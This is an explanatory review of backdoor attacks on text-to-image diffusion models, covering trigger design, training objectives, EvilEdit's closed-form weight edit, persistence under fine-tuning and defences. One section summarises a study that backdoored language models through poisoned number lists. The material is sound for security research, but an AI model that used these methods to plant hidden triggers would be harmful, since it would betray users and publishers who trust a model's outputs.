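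Ruiz and colleagues trained the model on five subjects, using captions with the correct class word, a wrong one or none. They measured the similarity between the generated and real pictures with features from DINO, an image network that distinguishes well between objects of the same kind. The similarity was 0.744 with the correct word, 0.454 with a wrong word and 0.303 with none. When the caption called a backpack a "can", some of the generated backpacks were cylindrical. A backdoor uses a wrong class word on purpose, so the word's existing meaning interferes with the target in the same way.

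### From personalization to backdoor

Huang and colleagues tested both methods as attacks in the study that introduced the "[V]" and "beautiful car" triggers mentioned earlier. They trained Stable Diffusion on four to six pictures of one object, such as a particular dog, paired with a trigger that named a different kind of object, such as "[V] car". The textual inversion attack learned a new token's vector, while the DreamBooth attack trained only the denoiser.

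The researchers generated 100 images for each combination of trigger and target, then used CLIP to measure whether each image was closer to the class named in the trigger or to the target's class. In the longer version of the study, with 15 targets and two triggers, textual inversion succeeded in 99.3% of the images on average and 93% at worst, for a toy duck. DreamBooth averaged 99% with "[V] fridge" but only 85% with "[V] car", where the results ranged from 44% for a bowl of berries to 100% for a cat. The model's concept of a car may be harder to override than its concept of a fridge. The test checks only the general class, so if the target is a specific dog, an image of any dog counts as a success.

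Huang and colleagues also varied how many of the six training images showed the target, a dog. For the trigger "[V] car", the other images showed cars generated by the clean model.

| Dog pictures out of six | Textual inversion, "[V] car" | Textual inversion, "[V] fridge" | DreamBooth, "[V] car" | DreamBooth, "[V] fridge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
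| 3 | 75% | 49% | 0% | 60% |
| 4 | 73% | 77% | 3% | 100% |
| 5 | 98% | 99% | 15% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 77% | 100% |

One or two dog pictures out of six had almost no effect. Because the total was always six, the experiment measures how consistent the pictures have to be but doesn't test whether a single dog picture, without any car pictures, would be enough. A trigger seems to need a clear majority of matching examples, and DreamBooth with "[V] car" needs all of them to match.

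### Which word carries the target

Textual inversion stores the target in the vector for a new dictionary entry. Huang and colleagues first tied "[V]" alone to a particular drinks can. The prompt "[V] can" also produced that can, but "[V] car" produced cars with a texture like the can's. The vector had apparently stored features that the model could apply to other objects.

The new entry can also be a whole phrase. When Huang and colleagues made "[V] dog" a single entry for the can, "[V] can" no longer produced the target. They also made "beautiful car" a single entry, using pictures of a dog. The tokenizer treats the phrase as one new token with its own vector. "Beautiful" and "car" keep their old vectors, so prompts with either word alone still produced normal pictures. The tokenizer has to find the exact phrase, so a misspelling should be enough to avoid the trigger.

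DreamBooth does not add a new vocabulary entry for the target. It represents "beautiful car" with two existing tokens, so training has to change how the denoiser responds to them. The example pictures suggest that rare and ordinary words behave differently. After training on "[V] car" with pictures of a dog, "[V]" was mainly responsible for producing the dog, while "car" still produced cars. After training on "beautiful car", the model's response to both words had changed, even when they appeared separately.

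A likely explanation is that the clean denoiser responds strongly to "car" and hardly at all to "[V]". A moderate change in the weights can give "[V]" an effect but is too small to reverse the effect of "car" on its own. Both words in "beautiful car" already have strong effects that training has to overcome. The frozen text encoder gives each word much the same vector in other prompts, so the changes also affect "a beautiful house" and "a red car". Ruiz and colleagues had the same difficulty with "unique".

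However, the measurements in the same study are hard to reconcile with the claim that "car" keeps its meaning. Huang and colleagues generated 100 images of each of seven ordinary objects with every backdoored model. The DreamBooth model with the trigger "[V] car" and a dog as its target drew a recognisable car for only 15 of the 100 prompts that asked for one. Across the five models with that trigger, the average was about 10. With "[V] fridge" as the trigger and a dog as the target, the model drew no recognisable backpacks, bowls, cans or fridges at all, five clocks and one car, but all of its dogs were recognisable. (The textual inversion models did about as well as the clean model on these prompts.)

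These prompts share only a few opening words, such as "a photo of", with the prompt that contains the trigger. The target had therefore probably spread to those words, or to the denoiser's output in general. Asking which word in the trigger produces the target makes little sense when nearly every prompt no longer produces its own subject.

The set-up may have caused part of the damage. Huang and colleagues used the default settings of a public DreamBooth implementation and do not mention the prior-preservation loss, which is meant to prevent this kind of drift. Their "[V]" was also not a rare token, because the tokenizer split it into "[", "V" and "]", much like the random strings that Ruiz and colleagues advise against. It is plausible that a new concept binds mostly to a rare token, but so far the only evidence is a few pictures.

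### Making a word withhold its concept

The same mechanism can limit what people do with a published concept. Someone who shares a token for the Eiffel Tower may want others to make posters with it but not fake news pictures of the tower on fire. In *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained tokens that work normally unless the prompt also contains a censored word. The model then draws something harmless, such as a red teapot.

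This requires a second term in the loss. Write $\ell(v; y, x)$ for the textual inversion loss with caption $y$ and picture $x$. The publisher looks for

$$v_* = \arg\min_v\Bigl[\,\ell(v; y, x) + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(v;\, y\oplus w_i,\, x_i)\Bigr]$$

where $x$ shows the concept, $w_i$ is a censored word and $x_i$ is the harmless picture for that word. The first term keeps the token useful, and the second ties each censored word to its substitute.

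Training changes only $v$, so "fire" keeps its old vector and still works in prompts without the new token. The trigger is the combination of "fire" and the new token. The frozen network turns the trained $v$ into a tower when the prompt lacks "fire" and into a teapot when the prompt includes it. Because the restriction is part of the published vector, it also works on a user's own copy of Stable Diffusion.

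Wu and colleagues tested four cases, each with one censored word, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Human inspectors judged that 99% to 100% of the images failed to show the forbidden combination, compared with 2% to 23% for ordinary tokens. The test is lenient because any harmless picture counts as a success, but a harmless picture is all the publisher needs. On benign prompts, the pictures resembled the original concept slightly less than before.

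The trigger did not depend on exact wording. The training captions put the censored phrase directly before the new token, but the phrase activated the block wherever it appeared, and "fire" without "on" activated it 99.5% of the time. When Wu and colleagues used a wider range of captions for the censored examples, arbitrary words also began to activate the block, probably because the vector had come to link unfamiliar wording with the teapot. They solved this by varying only the captions without censored words, which gave the training more examples where the block should stay inactive.

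A single vector can also hold only a limited amount of detail. Wu and colleagues censored "on fire", "burning" and "nazi" in the same token, each with its own substitute picture. The protection rate stayed at 99%, but the substitutes began to merge, so that an alarm clock and an elephant statue took on the shape of the red teapot. According to the researchers, a vector of about a thousand numbers cannot fit every picture in detail, so training settles on something like their average. Longer lists also made the token work less well in ordinary use. Using three vectors instead of one gave more faithful pictures. The method covers only the words on the list, so a publisher has to think of synonyms in advance.

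### Many triggers in one model

Merging becomes more serious when many backdoors share the same weights. In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that pass through several people, each of whom adds new backdoors. (This is a different team from the one behind *Assimilation Matters*.) In their set-up, a trigger affects only one source concept. For example, a rare word in front of "sunglass" produces an image of a sandwich, but the same word elsewhere should have no effect.

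Wang and colleagues describe two ways in which these backdoors can interfere. One concept may become tied to several incompatible targets, so training pushes it toward all of them at once. The attention maps of different concepts may also overlap, which mixes their content in the same part of the picture. When enough conflicts accumulate, ordinary pictures deteriorate too, a collapse earlier researchers called implosion.

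To measure the interference, the experiment had eight attackers retrain Stable Diffusion 1.5 one after another with the same method, dividing a total of 50 to 500 source-target pairs among them. It recorded the attack success rate and the share of benign prompts that still produced the right picture. The table shows the results for LAION prompts, as judged by humans. Nightshade is a method for poisoning training data so that particular prompts produce the wrong picture.

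| Method | Success, 50 pairs | Success, 500 pairs | Benign prompts correct, 50 pairs | Benign prompts correct, 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | 78.3% | 25.8% | 60.1% | 22.4% |
| Rickrolling | 74.2% | 62.7% | 91.3% | 80.8% |
| BAGM | 67.5% | 58.6% | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Nightshade | 81.8% | 86.7% | 83.2% | 59.1% |
| Hydra | 98.8% | 97.5% | 98.3% | 96.6% |

EvilEdit, which edits the cross-attention weights directly, degraded most. Nightshade's targets still appeared with 500 pairs, but many benign prompts produced wrong images. Hydra, which Wang and colleagues designed for this situation, declined very little on either measure.

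People judged only 100 random images per model, which left at least 400 pairs unchecked when a model had 500. An automatic check with CLIP gave similar results. The experiment also can't show which kind of interference caused the losses, or how much of the damage came simply from retraining a model eight times.

Hydra first looks for a suitable trigger for each pair. It scores a rare word $t$ by its effect on the text encoder's output before any backdoor training:

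$$s(t) = \lambda_{1} S_{\text{align}}(t) - \lambda_{2} S_{\text{dev}}(t) - \lambda_{3} S_{\text{conc}}(t) - \lambda_{4} S_{\text{inter}}(t)$$

The alignment term $S_{\text{align}}$ is high when adding the word moves a prompt's embedding towards the target. The other three terms are penalties. $S_{\text{dev}}$ measures how far the prompt moves from its original embedding, $S_{\text{conc}}$ measures how alike different prompts become once they contain the word, and $S_{\text{inter}}$ measures how much the word disturbs prompts that belong to other pairs. A good trigger therefore moves prompts slightly towards its target from the start. Ruiz and colleagues, by contrast, wanted an identifier with as few associations as possible.

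Training then has two stages, the first of which adapts the text encoder. The attacker trains the encoder together with a small classifier, later discarded, that predicts from the encoder's output which backdoor, if any, a prompt contains. The classification loss pushes the embeddings of different pairs apart. A second loss pulls the embedding of each triggered prompt towards CLIP's vectors for pictures of its target.

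The second stage trains the denoiser and the encoder together. It uses clean examples, triggered examples, and captions that contain the trigger in an unrelated context, paired with their original pictures. The model learns from these captions to ignore the trigger unless the right source concept is present. They serve the same purpose as the benign captions in Rickrolling's utility loss, but they are more specific because they contain the trigger.

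With 50 pairs, Wang and colleagues tested the trigger search and the two-stage training separately:

| Trigger | Training | Success | Benign prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.1% | 74.0% |
| Chosen by search | Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.0% | 82.7% |
| Random | Two-stage | 92.5% | 45.3% |
| Chosen by search | Two-stage | 98.8% | 98.3% |

With random triggers, the two-stage training made the attack more successful but did more harm to benign prompts than ordinary fine-tuning. Forcing the encoder to separate badly chosen words apparently disturbs the meanings around them. The choice of trigger therefore matters a great deal here, though it hardly mattered for the single-character triggers in Rickrolling. When Wang and colleagues varied the weights of the two first-stage losses, the success rate rose mainly with the weight of the classifier's loss, while benign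 accuracy stayed stable over a fairly wide range. They did not test the unrelated captions on their own, so their contribution is unknown.

The trigger's position also mattered. It succeeded in 98.8% of images when placed directly before the source concept and in 88.7% when placed at the end of the prompt, which fits the causal mask described earlier. It still succeeded in 97.8% when placed directly after the source concept, so the vectors at its own position and in the padding can produce most of the effect. However, benign accuracy was 13 points lower with that placement.

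In example pictures, a wrong trigger left the source concept unchanged, and different triggers in front of the same concept produced different targets. This is good evidence that the trigger-concept pairs can stay separate, at least when one method has planted them all. But when Wang and colleagues planted Hydra's backdoors and then applied five other attacks to the same model, Hydra's success rate fell from 98.8% to 89.2%.

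## How does a denoiser learn the link when the text encoder is left unchanged?

The invisible character that turned a dog in an umbrella into a cat comes from BadT2I, an attack that Zhai and colleagues designed to change only the denoiser. The text encoder is unchanged, so the text embedding still describes a dog, and the denoiser has to learn to draw a cat from it.

All it has to go on is the small difference that the trigger makes to the embedding. Write $C$ for the text embedding without the trigger and $C + D$ for the embedding with it. If training changes a value projection from $W_V$ to $W_V + M$, the value vectors for the triggered prompt become

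$$(C + D)(W_V + M) = (C+D)W_V + CM + DM$$

The attacker wants $DM$ to be large, so that the trigger has an effect, and $CM$ to be close to zero for every benign prompt. If the trigger's trace $D$ were half as large, $M$ would have to be twice as large to produce the same $DM$. The same reasoning applies to the key projections. BadT2I also trains the rest of the denoiser, so later layers can help amplify a faint trace.

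### One objective for each kind of target

For an image patch, Zhai and colleagues pasted a small picture into the upper left corner of ordinary captioned images and put the trigger at the front of the captions. The loss is the usual one:

$$L_{\text{patch}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z^{p}_t, t, c_\tau) - \epsilon \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $z^p_t$ is the noisy latent of the patched picture and $c_\tau$ is the text embedding of the caption with the trigger. The rest of the picture still fits the caption, so the patch is the only part the denoiser can't already predict from the words.

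A second loss keeps benign prompts working. It compares the denoiser in training with $\hat\epsilon$, a frozen copy of the clean one:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \hat\epsilon(z_t, t, c) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

The two networks start out identical, so the regularisation loss $L_{\text{reg}}$ is zero until backdoor training changes the predictions on benign inputs. Training minimises $\lambda L_{\text{patch}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{reg}}$, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

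Replacing an object takes a different approach, in which the frozen copy also acts as a teacher. Suppose a training picture shows a cat and has the caption "a cat on a sofa". The teacher receives the noisy picture with that caption. The student receives the same noisy picture, but its caption is the trigger followed by "a dog on a sofa". The loss is

$$L_{\text{object}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z^{b}_t, t, c^{\,b \to a}_{\tau}) - \hat\epsilon(z^{b}_t, t, c^{b}) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

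where $b$ stands for the cat, $a$ for the dog, and $b \to a$ for the swap in the caption. Changing the words and leaving the pictures alone means that nobody has to edit a dog out of a photograph. A set of dog pictures with their original captions supplies the regularisation loss, so "dog" without the trigger keeps its meaning.

Zhai and colleagues used only 250 cat pictures and 250 dog pictures. With so few examples, the ordinary loss could make the student overfit to those particular cats, so the researchers trained it to copy the predictions of the clean teacher model, which reflect what that model has learned about cats in general.

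The style objective works the same way but needs no special pictures. The teacher's caption ends with a phrase such as "black and white photo", and the student's caption has the trigger instead. Lin and colleagues later used the same kind of objective to add a zebra beside the dog.

BadT2I trains a student to match the noise predictions of a teacher that is given the target text. Its loss is lowest when the student predicts the same noise for "dog" plus the trigger as the teacher does for "cat", so the two text embeddings don't need to move closer together. Rickrolling also trains a student to copy a teacher, but it compares their text embeddings.

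The patch objective has no teacher because no caption would make the clean denoiser draw the exact patch in the chosen corner. An encoder-side backdoor could hardly produce the patch either, since it relies on a clean denoiser.

### Patches are easier than cats

Zhai and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on four GPUs, with 16 examples per step. The shortest run took under two hours. The table compares their success rates with those from the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, who repeated the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one target of each kind. Lin and colleagues also measured how much of the rest of the prompt the attack preserved.

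| Target | Training steps (Zhai) | Success (Zhai) | Success (Lin) | Preservation rate (Lin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image patch, three designs | 2,000 | 88.5% to 98.8% | 99.6% | 89.7% |
| Dog to cat | 8,000 | 65.8% | 40.3% | 82.2% |
| Motorbike to bicycle | 8,000 | 73.0% | – | – |
| Black-and-white photo | 8,000 | 75.7% | 91.3% | 90.7% |
| Watercolour or oil painting | 8,000 | 60.1% and 64.9% | – | – |

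Zhai and colleagues judged success with a separate image classifier for each kind of target instead of GPT-4o, so the two success columns are only roughly comparable. Success is highest for patches in both columns, but only one column shows styles to be much easier than objects.

Training each attack for more steps than the table lists did not help much. Zhai and colleagues conclude that denoisers learn about pixels faster than about meaning. That may be right, but the cats in their examples were all different, while the patches were the same pixels in the same place every time, so every training step on a patch pushed the weights in nearly the same direction.

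Lin and colleagues suggest that the attack works best when the target doesn't conflict with the prompt. A patch or a style can be added to an image of a dog, but a cat has to replace the dog. Conflict can't be the whole explanation, because Rickrolling nearly always produced a cat on the same task. Rickrolling removes the dog from the text embedding before the embedding reaches the denoiser. In BadT2I, the embedding still contains everything that normally produces a dog, and the trigger has to outweigh it at every denoising step.

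The training data may add to the difficulty. The student denoiser is trained on triggered captions about dogs only together with noisy pictures of cats. If the first steps of generation produce something dog-shaped, the denoiser might finish the dog, because backdoor training never included a half-formed dog with a triggered prompt. Nobody seems to have checked this, although comparing the early steps of successful and failed pictures would be a fairly easy test.

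One denoiser can learn triggers for all three kinds of target. Zhai and colleagues trained a single model with the rare tokens "alz", "zshq" and "sks" as triggers for a patch, a cat and a black-and-white style. The success rates were 98.1% for the patch, 61.8% for the cat and 72.9% for the style, close to those of the separate models.

### What the trigger attends to

Zhai and colleagues plotted the trigger's attention map in each kind of backdoored model, using the prompt "A dog runs across the field" with the trigger in front. In the patch model, attention concentrated on the corner with the patch. In the style model, it spread over the whole image. In the object model, it fell on the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, such as the nose, whiskers and ears.

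The object map suggests that the trigger works like a modifier, with "dog" still producing a four-legged animal in a field and the trigger adding what is needed to make it a cat. This would also explain why the trigger turned "puppy" into a kitten. The frozen text encoder gives "puppy" and "dog" related vectors, so a change the denoiser has learned to make to dogs should carry over to puppies, while the word "puppy" itself makes the animal young.

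The training objective makes such a map likely. At the start of training, the student hardly notices the trigger, so its prediction is roughly the clean model's prediction for the dog caption. The error it has to correct is then about

$$\hat\epsilon(z^b_t, t, c^{b}) - \hat\epsilon(z^b_t, t, c^{\,b \to a})$$

which is the difference between what the clean model expects for a cat and for a dog. This difference should be large around the whiskers and close to zero in the grass. By the same reasoning, the error for a patch lies in one corner and the error for a style lies everywhere. The three maps therefore match the places where training had something to correct.

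But an attention map doesn't include the value vectors, so an image position can attend strongly to the trigger and receive almost nothing from it. Lin and colleagues show a similar mismatch in EvilEdit, a different attack. The attention map for "dog" still covers the animal in the image, even though that animal is now a cat.

The trigger's map can also miss part of its influence. If the denoiser reacts to the trace the trigger leaves in the vector for "dog", the effect shows up in the map for "dog" instead.

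A finished attention map also can't show what caused what. The trigger may have produced the whiskers, or the whiskers may have formed for another reason and the attention to the trigger followed. Zhai and colleagues take their maps as confirmation that the trigger guides the generation, but they show only one prompt for each kind of target, so the maps are better treated as illustrations. A stronger test would be to blank out the trigger's value vector at its own position and check whether the dog comes back.

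### Why the trigger absorbs the change

Each triggered caption contains about a dozen ordinary words besides the trigger, and the denoiser could have associated the patch with any of them. It could also have learned to draw the patch on every picture, which would fit every triggered example.

The benign examples keep the denoiser from linking the patch to ordinary words. "Dog", "field" and "a" all appear in captions whose pictures have no patch, so any change that makes these words produce one raises the regularisation loss. The trigger appears only in captions that go with a patch. Over thousands of steps, the updates to the denoiser's response to ordinary words largely cancel out, while those to its response to the trigger add up. The updates build up along the trigger's vector, and some detectors look for this build-up.

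Most backdoor attacks on text-to-image models use rare tokens or odd characters as triggers. Zhai and colleagues tested whether common words would work too by training the patch backdoor with the phrase "I love diffusion". At first they took no special precautions, and the patch also appeared for prompts that contained only some of the words. Ordinary captions rarely contain "love" or "diffusion", so the benign examples had done little to teach the denoiser that these words alone should have no effect.

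They fixed this by changing the captions in the regularisation loss. Half the time they put some of the trigger's words at the front of a benign caption, and the other half they inserted the whole phrase later in the caption. Training on these counterexamples made the trigger more specific, so the patch appeared only when the complete phrase opened the prompt. The evidence is a direct before-and-after comparison of example pictures, without success rates.

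Liu and Zhang report a similar result for backdoored LoRAs. Most fragments of a trigger also activate the backdoor, as do most tokens close to the trigger in the text encoder's space. These tokens probably didn't appear in the benign examples often enough for the model to learn that they shouldn't activate it.

In BadT2I's object attack, every triggered caption is about a dog, so nothing in the training determines what the trigger should do in a prompt about a boat. Hydra includes triggered captions in unrelated contexts to address this kind of problem.

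Benign data can confine a backdoor to its trigger, but in some networks it is also needed for the trigger to acquire an effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, found this in tests on language models and a small digit classifier. The results are only an analogy for image generators, though I think the analogy is useful.

In one experiment, researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, a procedure known to pass on traits from one copy to another. The new model never answered Michael in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the new model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never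 answered other users in German. Neither training longer on the 5,000 lists alone nor replacing the ordinary number lists with general instruction data had this effect. When the prompts contained no names, the model no longer answered in German.

The digit classifier is closer to a patch backdoor, except that here the patch is the trigger. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. When they tested the patch on 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never carried it in training, the network classified 9.8% of the pictures as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch raised the figure to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of the other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the contrast between pictures of the same digits with and without the patch mattered more than the amount of data.

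They explain this with a regression model that has two inputs, one for the task (such as continuing a list of numbers) and one for the trigger. The share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present in a new task is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ express how strongly training resists giving the task or the trigger a new effect. The task is a much larger feature than a single name, so a small weight on it is enough and $a$ is far smaller than $c$. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is 0.03 without clean data, 0.63 with 5,000 closely matching clean examples and 0.76 with 100,000. Without clean data, the model blames the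 task, which is the cheaper explanation. Clean examples of the same task remove that option.

One of the language models did learn the German backdoor from poisoned lists alone once it had about 50,000 of them, which Clarke and colleagues say their formula can't explain.

An image model that linked the patch to the task in general, rather than to the trigger, would draw it on everything. Something like this may have happened in the DreamBooth attacks described above, where the training set contained only triggered captions.

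Whether benign data also strengthens an image trigger is unknown. Zhai and colleagues found that raising either the share of poisoned examples or the weight $\lambda$ made the patch more accurate. This does not necessarily contradict the analogy, because they measured the patch only on triggered prompts. A model that stamped the patch on every picture would score very well on that test without learning anything about the trigger. Clarke and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the trigger in a task outside the training.

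The regularisation loss did help in the same experiment. At every setting, it gave a more accurate patch and better benign pictures than mixing poisoned pairs into ordinary training data.

### Surviving further training

People who download a model often train it further on their own pictures. To test whether a backdoor survives this, Zhai and colleagues trained a model for 4,000 steps to put a patch in the corner of triggered pictures, then fine-tuned it on ordinary captioned images. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, the mean squared error between the target patch and that corner of the triggered pictures was still only 0.068.

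The explanation is again a lack of counterexamples. Ordinary captions contain no zero-width spaces, so the new training includes no examples of how the denoiser should respond to one. In the notation used earlier, fine-tuning changes the response to $C$ but provides little training signal to change the response to $D$.

When Zhai and colleagues inserted the trigger at the front of some of the new captions, the backdoor disappeared quickly, and the error reached the level of a model that had never had one. Inserting the trigger at random positions removed the backdoor much more slowly. The frozen text encoder encodes the same trigger character differently depending on what comes before it. The denoiser had apparently learned to respond to the encoding of a trigger at the front of the prompt, so pictures paired with its other encodings only partly counteracted the link.

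Fine-tuning is therefore a good remedy only for someone who knows both the trigger and its position. Zhai and colleagues tested it only on the patch, which was also the easiest target to plant, so cats and styles may fade sooner. Wang and colleagues report that Hydra's object swaps weakened gradually under further fine-tuning, and that LoRA training weakened them less than full training did. But Hydra also changes the text encoder, so it is a less direct test of what a denoiser retains.

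### Storing the link in a LoRA

A small set of added weights is enough to put a backdoor in the denoiser. *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) kept the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 frozen and trained a rank-4 LoRA on the denoiser for 50,000 steps. It paired each ordinary caption with its own image, and every caption containing the trigger with one fixed target image, whatever the caption described.

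The choice of trigger mattered here because some triggers barely changed the text embedding, and the denoiser then had trouble distinguishing triggered captions from clean ones. The size of $D$ would suggest this result, and a rank of 4 leaves little room to amplify such a small change. BadT2I succeeded with an invisible character as its trigger, but it could change every weight in the denoiser. That may be why it succeeded, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

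Lin and colleagues tested this attack on a dataset of celebrity faces, with "latte coffee" as the trigger. The attack reproduced the target image almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.001. However, training took about 29 hours, and the FID was 28.8, which they regard as a considerable loss of quality. The attention maps for the words in a triggered prompt all had much the same pattern, which makes sense for a fixed target image because the denoiser has to ignore what the individual words describe.

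A LoRA is harder to backdoor when it also has to do something useful. Lyu and colleagues found that fine-tuning a LoRA on poisoned data did not give a good backdoor when it also had a legitimate purpose, such as drawing attractive cars. They call the problem a semantic conflict, because the trigger "cool car" contains the word whose ordinary meaning the LoRA is supposed to improve. Their solution reached success rates of up to 99.8%, but it also changes the text encoder, so it doesn't show that a LoRA on the denoiser alone could resolve the conflict.

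### Transformer denoisers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1, whose denoiser is a U-Net. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use transformers instead, and in March 2026 Chen and colleagues described such models as "largely unexplored" for backdoors. Their attack on Stable Diffusion 3 left the denoiser clean.

The closest thing to a test is in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), which proposes a way to detect triggered prompts. Its main experiments use U-Net models and include BadT2I, with the zero-width space and the sentence "I like this photo." as triggers. It also tests the detector on two transformer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-α. However, a detector's accuracy provides little evidence about how a transformer stores the link or how much training it takes to plant one.

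How the denoiser learns the link may depend on its architecture. In a U-Net, the text embedding stays fixed, so training can change only how the denoiser uses it. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, the text vectors pass through the denoiser's layers together with the image features, and each layer updates both. Even with a clean text encoder, a backdoored denoiser of this kind could turn the vector for "dog" into something like the vector for "cat" partway through. Planting the same backdoor in one of these models and in PixArt-α, which has separate cross-attention layers and keeps the text embedding fixed, would show whether a denoiser that can rewrite the text vectors does so.

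## Can the link be written directly into the attention weights?

BadT2I needs thousands of training steps to change how the denoiser responds to a trigger. But the key and value projections are matrices, so anyone who knows what output a word should produce can calculate new matrices directly. Researchers first used this technique, called concept editing, to correct and update models.

### Making roses blue

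When a prompt asks for roses, Stable Diffusion usually draws red ones. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduced TIME, a method that can change this default. It takes a source prompt, such as "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, such as "a pack of blue roses". It then adjusts the projections so that "roses" in the source prompt gives nearly the same keys and values as "roses" in the destination prompt. TIME ignores the vector for "blue" because the word has no counterpart in the source prompt. The edit still changes the colour because the text encoder has already mixed "blue" into the destination prompt's vector for "roses".

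Write $W$ for a key or value projection in one cross-attention layer, and treat each text vector as a column, so that $Wc$ is the key or value for the vector $c$. If $c_i$ is the vector of a token in the source prompt and $c_i^*$ the vector of the same token in the destination prompt, TIME looks for the matrix $W'$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert W'c_i - Wc_i^* \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert W' - W \rVert_F^2$$

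The first term gives the source words the destination's output. The second keeps the edit small by penalizing the sum of the squared changes to the matrix's entries. A formula gives the exact minimum, so the edit needs no pictures or training. It takes about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card and changes 2.2% of the denoiser's parameters.

Orgad and colleagues tested 104 edits on Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with five related prompts that should change and five neighbouring ones that should not. For example, after an edit from "a dog" to "a green dog", a puppy should be green but a cat should not. The edited prompts gave the desired result in 88% of pictures, and the related prompts did so in 69%. Pictures from the neighbouring prompts looked normal 68% of the time, down from 90% before the edit.

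Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, tried to reduce these side effects. If an edit makes doctors female, they point out, it may also make teachers female, because TIME's penalty treats all changes to the matrix alike. Their method, UCE, adds a list $P$ of concepts that should keep their old output:

$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W'c_i - Wc_i^* \rVert_2^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W'c_j - Wc_j \rVert_2^2$$

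Here $E$ is the list of concepts to edit. They show that TIME is a special case in which the protected list contains only the coordinate axes of the embedding space, each with weight $\lambda$, instead of actual concepts. TIME's penalty therefore protects all directions weakly and equally, without giving any particular word strong protection.

UCE can also erase a concept by giving it the output of a more general one, such as "art" for an artist's name. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object one at a time, the share of recognisable pictures of the erased object fell from 78.2% to 2.6% on average, while other objects were unaffected. Erasing 100 artists' styles from one model did little harm to its ordinary pictures, but erasing 500 raised the FID from 14.5 to 72.4. The method is still in use, and *PIU* (2026), a study of removing people's identities from image generators,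 calls it one of the standard references.

### From correction to backdoor

TIME pairs tokens that occur in both prompts, so it has no obvious way to turn one object into another. *ReFACT* (2023) proposes a method for editing the text encoder instead. To compare this method with TIME on swaps such as "apple" to "avocado", the paper had to apply TIME to the padding positions only. UCE avoids the problem by pairing the last token of one phrase with the last token of the other.

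Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, used the same idea to plant a backdoor. (They are a different team from those behind *Assimilation Matters* and *Awakening the Hydra*.) The phrase to edit is now a trigger, such as "beautiful cat", and the destination is an unrelated target, such as "zebra". With $c_{tr}$ for the trigger's vector and $c_{ta}$ for the target's, the loss is

$$\lVert W'c_{tr} - Wc_{ta} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert W' - W \rVert_F^2$$

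At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $W'$ is zero:

$$(W'c_{tr} - Wc_{ta})\,c_{tr}^\top + \lambda (W' - W) = 0$$

Writing $\Delta = W' - W$ for the change and collecting its terms on the left gives

$$\Delta\,(c_{tr}c_{tr}^\top + \lambda I) = W(c_{ta} - c_{tr})\,c_{tr}^\top$$

Multiplying the row vector $c_{tr}^\top$ by the matrix in brackets only scales it by $\lVert c_{tr} \rVert^2 + \lambda$. Undoing the multiplication therefore means dividing by that number:

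$$W' = W + \frac{W(c_{ta} - c_{tr})\,c_{tr}^\top}{\lVert c_{tr} \rVert^2 + \lambda}$$

The change has rank one, like the edit that *TWIST* makes in the text encoder. Its effect on any text vector $x$ is

$$W'x = Wx + \frac{c_{tr} \cdot x}{\lVert c_{tr} \rVert^2 + \lambda}\; W(c_{ta} - c_{tr})$$

The edit shifts every word's output along the same direction, from the trigger's old output to the target's. How far a word's output moves depends on how much the word's vector overlaps with the trigger's. The trigger's output moves nearly all the way to the target's if $\lambda$ is small compared with the squared length of the trigger's vector.

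### An example in two dimensions

Suppose text vectors have only two numbers and $W$ is the identity matrix, so that before the edit each word's output equals its vector. Let the trigger be $(1, 0)$, the target $(0, 1)$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. The fraction in the formula is then $1/1.1$, or about 0.91, for the trigger, and the edited matrix is

$$W' \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & 0 \\ 0.91 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

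The table shows what happens to the trigger, the target and a benign word at $(0.6, 0.8)$. The last column adds a term that protects the benign word, as UCE would.

| Word | Output before the edit | After the edit | After the edit, benign word protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | (1, 0) | (0.09, 0.91) | (0.13, 0.87) |
| Target | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| Benign word | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.05, 1.35) | (0.53, 0.87) |

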